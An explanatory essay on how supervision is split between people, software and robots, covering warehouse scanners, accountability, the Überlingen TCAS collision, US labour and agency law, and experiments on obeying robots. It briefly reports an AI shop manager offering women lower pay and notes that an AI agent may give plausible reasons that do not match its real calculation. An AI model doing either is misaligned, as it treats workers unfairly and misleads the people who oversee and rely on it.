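# Who supervises whom when people and intelligent machines share a job

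## The parts of a supervisor's job and the people around a robot

A supervisor directs another party's work, checks it and answers for it to someone higher up. Supervisors and workers have traditionally both been people, although machines have set the pace of factory work since the assembly lines of the early twentieth century. Employers now use robots and software to do parts of the supervisor's job, and they also need people to supervise the robots. This raises questions about who gives orders to whom, who answers for a mistake, and who must be able to stop the machine.

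A collaborative robot, or cobot, shares a space with people without a fence, under safety limits on speed, force or distance. A typical one is a jointed arm on a workbench that holds a part steady while a worker drives in the screws. The term is falling out of official use. Manufacturing Dive reports that revised international and American safety standards now refer to a "collaborative application", and Packaging News' *What's in a name?* quotes the international text, ISO 10218-2:2025, to the same effect. The change makes sense because an arm that is harmless with a soft gripper can be dangerous with a blade.

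An autonomous mobile robot is a vehicle that finds its own way through a building, such as a low cart that takes medicines from a hospital pharmacy to the wards. Warehouses use mobile robots in very large numbers. Amazon deployed more than 520,000 robotic drive units over a decade, according to *Fulfillment of the Work Games* (Cheon and Erickson, 2025).

Algorithmic management is software, with or without AI, that assigns, monitors, scores or disciplines workers, such as an app that schedules a shop assistant's shifts. The OECD surveyed more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries and found at least one such tool in 90% of firms in the United States, 79% in four European countries and 40% in Japan. These figures are high partly because the broad definition includes tools that only collect data about workers.

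An AI agent is software that uses an AI model and tools such as email, payments or code to carry out a task over many steps. An agent asked to reorder an office's printer paper might compare prices, write to a supplier and pay the bill. An agent can also act as a manager, as at the Andon Market shop. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes language models in that role allocating responsibilities, suggesting collaborations and guiding workers through their tasks.

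### Six functions of supervision

A job title is a poor guide to who supervises whom. The U.S. Code defines a supervisor as someone who has any one of twelve powers over other employees, including the power to assign, reward, discipline or "responsibly to direct" them, and who uses it with independent judgment in the employer's interest. Sociologists use a shorter list of direction, evaluation and discipline, which *Algorithms at Work* (Kellogg, Valentine and Christin, 2020) takes from earlier work by Richard Edwards. A somewhat finer division is useful for work that people share with machines, because a machine can hold one part of direction or evaluation without the rest.

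The table below lists six functions. The first five entries for the human supervisor follow the official US task list in O*NET OnLine's *First-Line Supervisors of Helpers, Laborers, and Material Movers, Hand*. The entries for machines come from the OECD's list of fifteen uses of algorithmic management and from Cheon and Erickson's account of Amazon.

| Function | Human warehouse supervisor | Software or connected device |
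|---|---|---|
| Assigning tasks | Plans schedules and gives out duties | Allocates shifts, activities or clients |
| Instructing | Explains work orders | Displays the next item and its location |
| Monitoring | Reviews work in progress and at completion | Times the gap between two scans |
| Evaluating | Prepares performance appraisals | Calculates an hourly rate or a ranking |
| Disciplining | Recommends or starts promotions, transfers and disciplinary measures | Rewards good performance or sanctions poor performance |
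| Answering for the result | Faces consequences if the team's work goes wrong | No equivalent among the fifteen uses |

Some of these functions are easy to confuse. The National Labor Relations Board, which applies the US definition, distinguished assigning from instructing in *Oakwood Healthcare*, a 2006 decision on hospital nurses. Assigning means giving an employee a place, a shift or significant overall duties. Choosing the order of small tasks within that assignment does not count as assigning. In a warehouse, then, sending a worker to the kitchenware aisles for the evening is assigning, while sending her to shelf 14 and then to shelf 9 is instructing. Monitoring, such as logging a worker's scans, becomes evaluating when a person or program compares the record with a standard. Disciplining includes rewards as well as punishments, as it does for Kellogg and colleagues, because an employer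 can use either to enforce its directions.

The sixth function, answering for others' work, is the hardest to see because a supervisor can do everything else on the list without it, even when everyone involved is human. In the nurses' case, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Definition of “Supervisor” Under the National Labor Relations Act (NLRA)* (2013) recounts, the hospital argued that its charge nurses, who allocated staff to patients on each shift, were supervisors and should therefore be excluded from a proposed union bargaining unit. The Board agreed about twelve of them because they used independent judgment in assigning staff. It also found that none of the charge nurses "responsibly" directed anyone. To direct responsibly in the Board's sense, a person must have authority to correct the work and must risk some adverse consequence if others do it badly. The hospital did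 not discipline its charge nurses, or mark them down, for the failures of the staff they directed.

The parts of a supervisor's job are divided much further once software is involved. Cheon and Erickson spent two years studying workers at Amazon's warehouses, where handheld scanners and workstation screens instruct the workers and time them. Workers in online forums said that a newly hired picker, who retrieves items from storage, was expected to handle a little over 200 units an hour, and 420 in peak season. If a scanner registers no activity for more than a few minutes, the system logs "time off task" and the worker has to account for it. A human manager then decides whether to accept the explanation, clear the record or issue a warning, and several workers thought that good personal relations with managers helped. The software thus instructs, monitors and does much of the evaluating, while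 a manager still makes the disciplinary decisions. This evidence comes from online forums and sixteen interviews, none with a manager, so it shows how workers experience this division and not how Amazon would describe it.

Employers in general seem more reluctant to automate punishment than other functions. Across the six countries, the OECD found tools that reward good performance in 23% of firms and tools that sanction poor performance in 14%. California law makes a similar distinction. According to ITPro's *California bans firing by ‘robo boss’*, a 2026 act lets software assist in decisions to fire or discipline a worker but forbids employers to rely on it alone.

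### Four arrangements

The six functions can be divided between people and machines in many ways. Most workplaces resemble one of four arrangements, though a single workplace may contain several.

The most familiar arrangement is a person supervising a machine. A machinist starts a cobot, watches it, corrects its program and stops it when a part jams. Engineers call this supervisory control. Safety engineering largely assumes it, as *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements* (Mavridou, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) shows. The paper collects 361 written requirements for human-robot teams from 14 standards, reports and papers, and classes most of those on control and coordination as led by the human. The person also has the power to override the robot or shut it down. But when something fails, the robot detects the fault and puts itself into a safe state, the person usually chooses the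 response, and the two carry it out together.

Supervision runs the other way when a machine directs a person on a manager's behalf, as the scanner does at Amazon. The manager, or someone above the manager, has chosen the targets and rules, and the device passes on the resulting instructions one at a time. A robot may also lead briefly without acting for a manager. The five experts Mavridou and colleagues interviewed objected to the assumption that control runs mainly from human to robot. They said a robot must guide a person or briefly take precedence in some situations, such as when there are errors or time is short.

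People and machines can also work as peers, with neither directing the other. For example, a robot arm lifts a car door while a worker fits the hinge, and both follow a plan that somebody else made. The main difficulty is knowing whose turn it is. One requirement in the collection, from the US aviation regulator, is that a system indicate whether the operator or the machine should perform a particular operation at a given time. Peers in a human team would also monitor each other's work. Nine requirements in the collection concern a robot's monitoring of the person. Another 35 cover the display of the robot's current state, but none concerns monitoring how well it performs.

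Finally, one person may watch many machines from a distance. For example, an employee in a control room follows a fleet of delivery robots on a screen and steps in when one gets stuck at a kerb. This is a form of supervisory control, but the person sees each machine only now and then, and mostly through the data it sends. The largest number of robots that one person can attend to is called the fan-out.

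### The parties behind a robot

Several firms contribute to a robot on a warehouse floor, and each controls something the others do not. The maker designs the machine, including its motors, sensors and built-in safety functions. The international safety standard for industrial robots follows this division of labour. *A3 Announces Revises Standard for Industrial Robot Safety*, a trade association's announcement, indicates that the first part of the standard is for manufacturers. ISO (2025), which publishes the standard, describes the robot at that stage as partly completed machinery and devotes the second part to its integration into a complete system.

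That second step is the job of the integrator, the firm that builds purchased robots into a working production cell. The integrator chooses the gripper, writes the task program and arranges the safeguards. Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content* explains that a "robot cell" is a robot application with safeguards that protect people, and that these need not include a fence. Laser scanners, light curtains or the robot's own safety functions can be used instead. So a robot may be safe in one building while an identical robot is unsafe in another, because of choices the maker never saw.

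The software supplier writes the program that plans the work and decides which settings the customer may change. The employer decides whether to buy the system, where to use it, how many people to put beside it and what output to demand. The shift manager decides only who works where during the shift, when to pause the line and whether to report a fault. The operator works at the machine and can start it, stop it and clear a jam. One firm may fill several of these roles. Amazon, for example, is both employer and software supplier, because it directs its warehouse workers with an in-house system.

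### A warehouse cell

These parties appear together in an invented example, a warehouse that ships household goods. In one of its cells, a picker takes items from the shelves and puts them into a bin on a mobile robot, which carries the full bin to the packing benches. Scheduling software, licensed from a supplier, splits each customer's order into single picks. It sends a shelf number to the picker's scanner and a meeting point to the robot. A shift manager looks after this cell and several others. An outside integrator installed the robot and maintains it over a remote connection, which lets its technicians change the robot's map, speed and safety zones.

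The formal reporting lines are simple. The picker, who also operates the robot and can press its stop button, reports to the shift manager. The shift manager reports to the site manager, who reports to the employer's head office. The integrator's technician reports to the integrator, which owes the employer whatever their contract promises. The robot and the scheduling software have no reporting line, and the shift manager is accountable for their daily use.

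In practice, orders depart from this in several ways. The shift manager may speak to the picker twice in an evening, while the scanner, at 200 picks an hour, issues up to 1,600 instructions in an eight-hour shift. Head office enters the target rate directly into the software, so the shift manager has to enforce a number she did not choose. If the integrator raises the robot's speed, the picker has to work faster to keep up. This is in effect an order, but it never passes through the shift manager. She has the right to pull the picker away to help a new colleague, but the software will show the picker as idle until somebody enters a code for the time. Cheon and Erickson describe this at Amazon, where staff record by hand the work that the system cannot track.

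Pickers also get around the system's instructions. Amazon workers told the researchers that, when the system gave them a route with widely scattered items, some logged out for five minutes until it gave the route to someone else, then logged back in for a better one. Neither a chart of who instructs whom nor the software's own record would show this.

### Responsibility, accountability, liability and blame

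Suppose the robot turns a corner at full speed and breaks the picker's ankle. The warehouse moved two racks the week before, and people now walk where the robot's map shows an empty lane. The integrator's technician knew about the move but put off updating the map.

Blame is holding someone at fault, and people often do it on poor information. A colleague who saw only the collision may blame the picker for standing in the lane. Responsibility is the moral relation that makes it fair to praise or blame someone for an outcome. On the facts given, responsibility lies mainly with the technician, who knew of the danger and could have removed it. Other facts could shift it, such as the employer having refused to pay for the update.

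Accountability is the duty to explain one's conduct to someone who can impose consequences. The shift manager has that duty to the site manager, who will ask why nobody closed the lane, even if her answer clears her completely. In the OECD's survey, 28% of managers who use algorithmic tools reported unclear accountability for wrong decisions, slightly more than reported any other concern.

Liability is the legal duty to pay or be punished for harm, and it can exist without moral fault. In many countries the employer or its insurer would have to compensate the picker for a workplace injury even if nobody at the warehouse had been careless. If the technician had updated the map on time and the robot had struck the picker because of a fault nobody could have foreseen, the duty to compensate would remain, but it would be much less clear that any person was responsible. Some philosophers call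 such a case a responsibility gap.

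## Can a robot be a supervisor? The arguments for and against

Software in some warehouses already instructs workers, monitors them and does much of the evaluating. The main argument against calling such a machine a supervisor concerns a function it does not perform, which is answering for the result:

1. A supervisor answers for the work of subordinates.
2. Answering for work requires giving reasons for how one directed it, and being open to sanction if it goes badly.
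3. A robot can do neither in the relevant sense.
4. A robot can therefore direct people but cannot supervise them.

A blunter version of the argument, that a computer must never make a management decision because nobody can ever hold it accountable, has circulated for decades. RedMonk, a firm of technology analysts, quotes it as a maxim attributed to an IBM presentation of the 1970s. Under this maxim machines could not even direct, but that follows only if whoever answers for a decision must also make it. In large organisations, people answer for decisions that others make, as a hospital director does for thousands of decisions she never saw.

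### Must a supervisor answer for others' work?

The history of American labour law gives the first premise some support. In 1947 Congress was drafting a list of the powers that make someone a supervisor, such as hiring, discharging and assigning. Senator Ralph Flanders complained that the list covered "everything except the basic act of supervising", in a speech that the National Labor Relations Board's *Oakwood Healthcare, Inc* (2006) reprints. Personnel departments were taking over transfers and discipline, which could leave a foreman with few of the listed powers. He still decided which job came next and who did it, and his superiors held him responsible if the work went badly. Congress added the words "responsibly to direct" to cover him. Flanders's foreman had lost formal powers but kept the responsibility, which made his position almost the reverse of a scheduling program's.

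The same decision provides a counterexample, because the twelve charge nurses whom the Board classed as supervisors did not answer for the staff they assigned. But clinical managers stood above them in the hospital's reporting line. So the premise is too strong as a claim about every supervisor. It is more plausible as a claim about the whole line, that someone above the worker who is close enough to know the work must answer for it. A machine could hold a low position in that line without breaking this rule.

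### Reasons and sanctions

The philosopher Sven Nyholm (2017) explains what a machine would need in order to give reasons. In *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, he grades agents by what they can do. The simplest agent pursues a goal in a way that responds to its surroundings, like a robot that looks for objects of a certain shape and drops them in a bucket. A more advanced agent also follows rules, and may do so under an authority that can stop it or take over. A responsible agent can also understand criticism of its conduct, and either defend that conduct or change it on the basis of principles. Nyholm concludes that a self-driving car pursues goals, follows traffic rules and defers to a driver or to engineers, much as a small child follows its parents' rules, but is not a responsible agent because it cannot discuss the reasons for what it does.

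This conclusion does not apply directly to AI agents built on language models. If a picker asks why she has to change aisles, such an agent can give a reason, respond to her objection and change the instruction. This outward behaviour is close to what Nyholm requires. However, the agent may have composed a plausible reason afterwards that does not describe the calculation behind the instruction. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, lists uninterpretable decisions among the features that could make the usual ways of controlling an agent fail. People also invent reasons after the fact, so machines and managers differ only in degree here. A responsible agent must also be able to keep to its decision when it has a good reason, and an agent that gives way to every objection, or to none, is not weighing them.

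Sanctions are harder to apply to a machine. A warning or a dismissal affects a foreman because he wants to keep his wages and his reputation, and a robot has neither. Nyholm reports that another philosopher, Robert Sparrow, thinks it makes no sense to hold robots responsible, because they cannot suffer from punishment. An employer could subtract points from a score that the software is designed to maximise, but that would only be adjusting the software.

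How much this matters depends on the purpose of sanctions. If they are meant to improve future conduct, correcting a machine or withdrawing it from use may work at least as well as punishing a person. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, argue that AI agents are fundamentally software, and that technical controls suit them better than incentives and penalties. One such control is an application programming interface (API), which defines the requests that one program accepts from another. For instance, a payroll system could let a scheduling agent read the rota but reject any request to dock someone's pay, whatever the agent had concluded. They also rely on training that steers a model away from harmful actions, and on explanations that help users prevent or reverse mistakes. They consider software controls arguably stronger than the discipline the law imposes on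 human agents.

Kolt agrees that penalties designed for people may not work on software, but he argues that monitoring may also fail when agents act at unprecedented speed and scale. He thinks new technical and legal infrastructure is necessary. Desai and Riedl, by contrast, expect existing controls to suffice if developers keep improving them. In a warehouse, much would depend on how many decisions the software makes before anyone checks them. An employer can correct a program that issues a bad weekly rota much more easily than one that has already sent a thousand pickers on bad routes that evening.

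Sanctions also matter to the person who was wronged. When an employer reprimands a foreman for humiliating a worker, it acknowledges that he had no right to treat her that way. Retraining a model protects the next worker but gives no such acknowledgement to the one who was wronged. The employer can apologise in its own name, which is probably enough for an unfair shift assignment but may not be enough for a humiliation.

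### Lent authority and a person who answers

A defender of machine supervisors might start by noting that a foreman gets his right to give the picker orders from the employer and loses it when he leaves the job. It seems that an employer could give a machine the same authority by telling staff to follow its instructions.

Delegated authority can explain why people must follow a machine's instructions, but not how a machine could supervise them. A traffic light directs drivers on the city's authority, so a driver who runs a red light disobeys the city, and nobody regards the light as the driver's supervisor. A foreman accepts duties in exchange for his authority, such as explaining his decisions to the site manager, and a machine has no way of accepting them.

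A better reply is to split the job, so that the software directs the work and a named person answers for it. Flanders's speech shows that firms were already dividing the supervisor's job in the 1940s. But by the standard in the nurses' case, the person can properly answer for the work only if she has the authority to correct it and something to lose. If a shift manager can inspect, understand and change the software's assignments, she is supervising the picker and the software is her tool. If head office has locked the settings, she would suffer for decisions she could not correct and her accountability would be a formality, but the software would still not be a supervisor.

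Whether the software is called a supervisor seems to matter little if the picker gets sensible instructions and a competent person is accountable for them. But that person needs the power to change the instructions, whatever the software is called.

Nyholm reaches a similar position by asking what people and automated machines do together. He describes them as collaborators in a hierarchy, with people as the supervisors. He compares this to a parent who tells a small child to rake leaves and watches to make sure the child does it properly. The child does most of the work, but the parent set the goal and can step in. To illustrate moral responsibility, he gives the example of an adult who robs a bank with a child who carries the gun. The adult is responsible because he started and managed the robbery, and because only he is a fully responsible agent.

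Nyholm would look for the people responsible for a machine by asking who supervises it, who can start or stop it, whose preferences it follows, who is best placed to observe it, and who broadly understands how it works. In the invented warehouse, the answers are different people. Head office sets the target rate, so the scheduling software follows its preferences. The supplier understands the program best. The picker sees most directly what it is like to carry out the instructions, but her stop button halts only the robot, not the program that sends her to the next shelf. Nyholm concedes that dividing responsibility among several people is very difficult, and he applies his account only to machines that people can control, update or at least stop.

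Some philosophers accept that people supervise such machines but deny that people and machines collaborate, because acting together requires capacities that current machines lack. They hold that a person is responsible for a robot as she is for any tool she uses. On both accounts, an order from a scanner comes, in the morally important sense, from the people who decided which orders it would issue.

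### A machine whose orders outrank a controller's

Airliners carry a machine whose orders take precedence over those of an air traffic controller. The traffic alert and collision avoidance system, or TCAS, is a last defence for when controllers have failed to keep two aircraft apart. A unit in each aircraft queries the radio transponders of nearby aircraft and calculates how soon they will be at their closest. It first alerts the pilots to the traffic. If the danger persists, it issues a "resolution advisory", a spoken order to climb or descend, usually about half a minute or less before the closest approach. The two units coordinate by radio, so one crew hears "climb" and the other "descend".

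Late on 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner and a Boeing cargo aircraft were converging at the same altitude near Überlingen in southern Germany. The Tupolev carried 69 people, many of them schoolchildren, and the Boeing had a crew of two. Skyguide, a Swiss company, controlled the airspace from Zurich, where one controller was covering two workstations while his colleague rested. Maintenance work had disabled some of his warning equipment and the main telephone system. He noticed the conflict late and told the Tupolev to descend. Seven seconds later TCAS, the automatic collision-avoidance system on board the aircraft, ordered the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend.

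The Tupolev's crew now had two incompatible orders. The controller, who did not know about the TCAS order, repeated his instruction to descend, and the crew kept descending. The Boeing's pilots obeyed TCAS and descended as well. The aircraft collided about half a minute after the first TCAS orders, and all 71 people on board died.

The German investigators concluded in 2004 that the immediate causes were the controller's late intervention and the Tupolev crew's descent against the TCAS order. They also found the rules on TCAS incomplete and partly contradictory. International rules now require pilots to follow a TCAS resolution advisory even if it contradicts the controller, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. Once the pilots report the advisory, the controller must not try to change the aircraft's path until it is clear of the conflict.

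There are good reasons to give the machine priority here: the problem is narrow, the time is short, and each unit receives the instructions the other has given its crew, which the controller may not. The scheme also depends on both crews obeying the same source. At Überlingen, either set of orders would probably have kept the aircraft apart if both crews had followed it, but each crew followed a different one. The taxonomy of human-robot requirements by Mavridou and colleagues includes a category meant to guarantee that people keep ultimate authority over the system and can override it. The TCAS rules complicate this common principle of safety engineering, because the pilots still fly the aircraft but the controller cannot overrule the machine at the moment of danger.

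Even so, TCAS is not the pilots' supervisor. It instructs them, and for less than a minute it monitors whether their path is changing fast enough. It does not assign them to flights, appraise them, discipline them or bear responsibility for the outcome. Engineers later corrected TCAS rather than punishing it, revising its software to reverse an order more readily when one aircraft was not complying. A Swiss court held people responsible, convicting four Skyguide employees of negligent homicide in 2007.

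An order can therefore be binding, and even outrank a human's, without being supervision. A warehouse scanner comes closer to supervising, although its instructions are trivial by comparison. It directs the picker throughout the shift, and her recorded responses count toward the evaluation of her work. Similarly, a worker should obey at once when a robot tells her to stand back from a moving arm, but it does not follow that the robot should also decide her hours.

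### Fairness, context and appeal

Whether a machine can be a supervisor is a separate question from whether workers should want one. The strongest argument in favour is probably consistency, since a program has no friends to favour and no bad moods. The business magazine SUCCESS cites a 2025 survey by Businessolver in which 42% of workers said they would be comfortable reporting to an AI manager, up from 26% a year earlier. The magazine attributes this to the hope of escaping favouritism and mood swings. However, few of the respondents can have had an AI manager, so the survey measured how they expected to feel.

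Human managers sometimes have favourites, and some of Amazon's warehouse workers thought it helped to be on good terms with theirs. A program that applied one rule to everyone would end that advantage, but the rule could be a bad one. A manager who favours his friends harms one team, while a flawed pay formula can affect every site that uses it. Even without favouritism, a program may produce a pattern of unequal treatment, as the AI manager of the Andon Market shop in San Francisco did when it offered women lower pay than a man. A program's errors are arguably easier to find, though, because an auditor can run the same case twice and change only the worker's sex, provided the employer allows it.

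Machines also keep track of more than a person can. James Young and Derek Cormier, who ran an early experiment on obedience to robots, suggest in the World Economic Forum's *Can robots be managers, too?* that a social robot in a management-like position could keep a perfect record of a project, schedule work in real time and remind people of complicated procedures. But good scheduling does not require authority over anyone. A human supervisor using the same program would have the same information, and she could ignore its advice when she knew something missing from its data. The case for giving the machine the final word is stronger where she would often override it for bad reasons, such as giving her friends the easy shifts.

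The main objection to machine supervisors is that they can miss facts that should affect a decision. Oliver Kayas, a workplace surveillance researcher at Liverpool Business School quoted in SUCCESS, describes algorithms that have proposed disciplining underperforming employees without access to facts such as a bereavement. A decent manager who knew that a warehouse picker's father had died that week would not send her a warning for working too slowly.

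One answer is to give the program the missing facts. An employer could connect it to the leave records, and an AI agent that reads messages could take account of a death that a worker mentions to it. This weakens the objection considerably when the fact is of a familiar kind. It helps less with circumstances that nobody thought to record, and it requires the worker to disclose her grief to a system that also scores her. Human managers miss such things too, sometimes because they never asked. Still, a manager with the discretion to excuse a grieving worker can also use it to excuse a friend, and no design removes this tension entirely.

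Another objection is that an employer owes workers reasons. Nyholm similarly describes responsible agents as equal enough to owe each other justifications and not merely to order each other about. A picker who asks why she has the heaviest aisle again is asking someone to defend the decision to her, and perhaps to be embarrassed by it. A generated explanation may be accurate even though nobody had to face her. The best reply is that the employer owes her the reasons and can give them through a person or in published rules, even if a machine passes on the order. Many human bosses explain nothing, so a clear rule and a truthful explanation might be an improvement. This reply works only if someone at the company knows the reason, which is doubtful if the decision came from a model that nobody there can interpret.

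Workers also need somewhere to take a complaint. Adjusting employees' grievances is one of the twelve powers in American law's definition of a supervisor. If the program that set the rate also rejects the complaint about it, the worker gets no independent review. An employer can solve this by naming a person who may reverse the program's decisions, and the program's detailed records could make an appeal easier to win than a dispute over what a foreman said. Some legislatures have begun to require this kind of human involvement in dismissals. But an appeal does little good if the person hearing it has two minutes for each case and usually trusts the software.

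These objections carry less weight if the robot is a colleague rather than a boss. According to The Ethics Blog (2020), a 2020 paper by Nyholm and Jilles Smids proposes criteria for a good colleague and concludes that robots can meet many of them in their outward behaviour. Robots also come closer to being good colleagues than good friends or lovers, because people care less about a colleague's inner life. Critics object that an artificial colleague can provide only some of the benefits of working together, and that it may displace the human colleagues who provide the rest.

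Nyholm and Smids's argument does not extend easily to supervisors. A robot that reliably passes the right tool does most of what a worker needs from a workmate, whether or not it has an inner life. But a supervisor has power over the worker's hours and record, so the worker reasonably wants to be able to hold the supervisor to account, as well as rely on their behaviour. A robot could therefore be a good workmate but unsuitable as a supervisor.

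### Two legal tests

Two definitions in American law bear directly on machine supervisors, though Congress wrote one for trade unions and legal scholars wrote the other for people who act on each other's behalf.

The National Labor Relations Act protects employees who organise and bargain collectively, but it excludes supervisors from that protection. Section 2(11), in the U.S. Code's *Title 29—Labor*, requires a supervisor to be an "individual", which seems to rule out a robot. The Act does not define "individual", but it lists individuals as one kind of "person", alongside corporations, partnerships, labour organisations and others. Using the narrower word strongly suggests that a supervisor must be a human being, and the list of persons does not mention machines.

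If a court overlooked that word, a program that allocates shifts would meet part of the definition, because it exercises one of the twelve powers, assigning, in the employer's interest. It is harder to say whether the program uses independent judgment, which the definition also requires. The National Labor Relations Board requires a person to act free of others' control and to form an opinion by comparing data, with more than routine discretion. Someone who staffs a shift by a fixed ratio of nurses to patients does not meet this standard, nor does someone who divides work solely to equalise workloads. Software that sends each order to the nearest idle picker would fail for the same reason.

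People fail this test too. On the day it decided the nurses' case, the Board also ruled that lead workers at a factory called Croft Metals were not supervisors. Fisher Phillips' *NLRB Rulings Regarding Supervisors Provide Clarity But May Spark Controversy* recounts that they managed teams, corrected poor work and moved people around, but pre-established guidelines limited their judgment. An AI agent that weighed each patient's condition against each nurse's training would come nearer to the standard than those lead workers did, because the Board, following the Supreme Court, considers how much discretion someone has, not what kind. The Board, writing about nurses in 2006, had no need to consider whether a model that its developer trained and its employer instructed is "free of the control of others". The agent would certainly fail to direct others "responsibly", because it faces no adverse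 consequences, but any one of the other powers would be enough.

The definition may matter more for the people around the machine. If software assigns the work and the shift manager only passes on its decisions, she may no longer exercise independent judgment. She could then stop being a supervisor under the Act and gain the protections of an ordinary employee, unless she keeps another of the twelve powers, such as discipline. An employer that automates its supervisors' decisions could therefore increase the number of workers who can unionise.

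The other definition comes from the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a 2006 summary of the common law by the American Law Institute. It is not legislation, but courts often rely on it. It defines an agent as a person who agrees to act on behalf of another, the principal, and under the principal's control, as a foreman does when he gives orders for his employer. *Autonomous Systems as Legal Agents* (Powell) quotes comment e to section 1.04, which rules out computer programs as either principals or agents. Kleinberger (2011), a textbook on agency law, applies the same rule to machines, even when they serve as intermediaries. The reason is that an agent must be able to hold legal rights and owe legal duties. The Restatement classes programs as instrumentalities of the people who use them.

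Under this rule, a robot that tells the picker to wait at the packing bench is passing on the employer's instruction, much as a loudspeaker would. This helps the picker because a tool has no authority of its own, so the employer cannot argue that the robot exceeded it, as employers sometimes can with a foreman. Unlike a foreman, the robot also owes the employer no duty of loyalty. Desai and Riedl think developers should train AI agents to be loyal and avoid conflicts of interest, which would imitate the duty without making the software a legal person.

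The comment describes programs as instrumentalities "at present", which Powell reads as leaving room for change. He argues that the Restatement's drafters had simple automated programs in mind, and that the law should recognise systems that can cope with unforeseen situations as persons for the purposes of agency. As a second-best option, he discusses law professor Shawn Bayern's proposal to put such a system in control of a limited liability company with no human members. The company would be the legal person and the software would direct it, at least until state legislatures changed their company laws to prevent this.

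A company run by software could presumably act as an employer's agent and give orders to the employer's staff. It could not be a supervisor under section 2(11), because it would not be an "individual". But the same Act counts any person acting as an employer's agent as an employer, so the company might become the pickers' employer in law.

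## Do people take orders from a robot? The experiments

An employer can put a robot in charge of a task, but only experiments can show whether people will do what it tells them. In most of these experiments, a robot asks a volunteer in the same room to do something. The results seem to conflict, partly because the experiments measure different reactions. A warehouse picker obeys a scanner when she walks to the shelf it displays. She trusts it when she relies on it to be right, for instance by not checking the shelf label. She accepts it as legitimate when she thinks it is entitled to send her there. A picker who fears a disciplinary warning may obey a scanner that she neither trusts nor accepts as legitimate.

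### A robot with the title of supervisor

One of the earliest experiments tested whether rank alone changes how people treat a robot. Hinds, Roberts and Jones (2004), in *Whose Job Is It Anyway?*, paid 292 students to collect parts in a mock depot with a partner called Chip. Chip was a man, a robot with a face, hair and clothes, or the same robot in a metal casing. Each student read in written instructions that Chip was their subordinate, peer or supervisor. The three appearances and three ranks made nine groups of about 32 students.

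The student read out a list of parts, Chip said which drawer held each one, and the student put the parts into bins on Chip's tray. A man in the next room steered the robot Chip and spoke through it, and he also played the human Chip. He used one script throughout and did not know which rank each student had read about, so he could not treat them differently because of it.

To measure reliance, the researchers planted five problems in the task, such as a drawer with too few connectors of the right colour. They checked on video whether the student consulted Chip about each problem. Afterwards they gave every student the same invented scores, between 72% and 100% for the four bins, so that each had some success and some failure to explain. In a questionnaire, the students reported how responsible they felt for the work and how much credit and blame they thought Chip deserved.

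The robot's rank made no significant difference to how much students relied on it. On a scale from 1 to 5, reliance was 4.41 for robot supervisors, 4.60 for robot peers and 4.51 for robot subordinates. Students also did not feel significantly less responsible under a robot supervisor. But on seven-point scales, they gave robot supervisors less credit than robot peers or subordinates (4.08, against 4.39 and 4.47) and clearly more blame (3.83, against 3.07 and 3.13).

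The students may have resented bosses more than robots. The human Chip also received the most blame and the least credit when he was the supervisor, although the differences were smaller. Hinds and colleagues compare this to the undeserving boss in the *Dilbert* comic strip and suggest that people react badly to a supervisor whose skills or authority do not match the title. Chip had little authority, whatever rank the instructions gave him. The student set the pace, and Chip answered questions but did not assign the work, appraise it or discipline anyone. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a title alone does not make people rely on a robot, but it does not show how they would treat a robot that really ran the depot.

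Appearance mattered more than rank for the students' sense of responsibility. They felt more responsible for the task with the metal robot than with the clothed one (5.02 against 4.64 out of 7), and most responsible when the metal robot was their subordinate (5.24). A humanlike appearance may encourage people to leave responsibility to a robot, which is a drawback if the worker is supposed to catch its mistakes. The effect could be larger with more humanlike robots, because these two did not look very different. Passers-by in a pilot study rated the clothed robot 3.69 out of 7 for human likeness and the metal one 2.90.

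Authority can make a robot less persuasive. The University of Toronto's *Humanoid robots that behave with less authority are more persuasive* describes an experiment by Shane Saunderson and Goldie Nejat, in which 32 volunteers did memory tasks and puzzles with a humanoid robot called Pepper. Some volunteers dealt only with Pepper, which acted as the experimenter. For the others, Saunderson was the experimenter and Pepper helped. After volunteers gave a first answer, Pepper tried to persuade them to change it, and it succeeded more often when it was the helper.

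Saunderson, who watched the sessions through a camera, told Popular Science (*Do we trust robots enough to put them in charge?*) that people who found only Pepper in the room looked around for a person, and that most were visibly uncomfortable for up to two minutes. That discomfort may explain part of the result. The experiment concerns trust more than obedience, since Pepper made suggestions rather than giving orders and the volunteers could keep their own answers. Persuasion still matters in some jobs that robots may do. Saunderson gave Scientific American (*To Better Persuade a Human, a Robot Should Use This Trick*) the example of a care home, where a resident may refuse a meal or a medicine and a carer has to spend ten or twenty minutes persuading them.

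### A robot that divides the work

A robot comes closer to supervising when it decides who does what. *Decision-Making Authority, Team Efficiency and Human Worker Satisfaction in Mixed Human-Robot Teams* (Gombolay, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2015) describes a test of this at MIT with 24 participants. Each worked with a wheeled robot and a human assistant, played by a researcher, to assemble parts of a Lego model. The team had to fetch, inspect and build eight kits, but the robot could only fetch. Two workers could not use the same fetching station at once, and the team had to finish each kit within ten minutes of starting to fetch it.

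Every participant went through three rounds, in varying order. In one they assigned all the tasks, in another they chose their own tasks and the robot assigned the rest, and in a third the robot assigned everything. The robot made its assignments with a scheduling program called Tercio, which used the time each worker needed for each task to look for a balanced division of the work. Tercio then put the tasks in order, checking at each step that the team could still meet the deadlines without two workers needing the same station at once. It repeated this for 25 different divisions and kept the best schedule.

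| Who assigned the tasks | Average planning time | Average assembly time |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | 315 seconds | 582 seconds |
| The participant and the robot | 108 seconds | 564 seconds |
| The robot | 30 seconds | 520 seconds |

The robot's schedules saved nearly six minutes compared with the participants' own, almost five in planning and only about one in assembly.

Participants were most willing to work with the robot again if it assigned all the tasks, and least willing if they had to assign the tasks themselves, although the researchers had expected people to want some say. Participants' comments help explain this result. One called planning for three workers "a headache", and another liked that a robot's schedule left out the team leader's ego. Gombolay and colleagues conclude that working in an efficient team may matter more to people than having control. They also found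 no significant link between idle time and satisfaction, although they had expected people to be happier when they spent less time waiting.

The preference may also have a simpler explanation than the researchers' conclusion suggests. Participants had to solve an unfamiliar puzzle on paper, under time pressure, and only once. A foreman who has scheduled the same crew for ten years might not find scheduling so difficult. Even in the laboratory, some participants disliked the robot's control. One wrote that "there is something soul-sucking about taking the thinking away from the workers". Others wanted the robot to assign the tasks but a person to be able to override it when they felt bored or overwhelmed.

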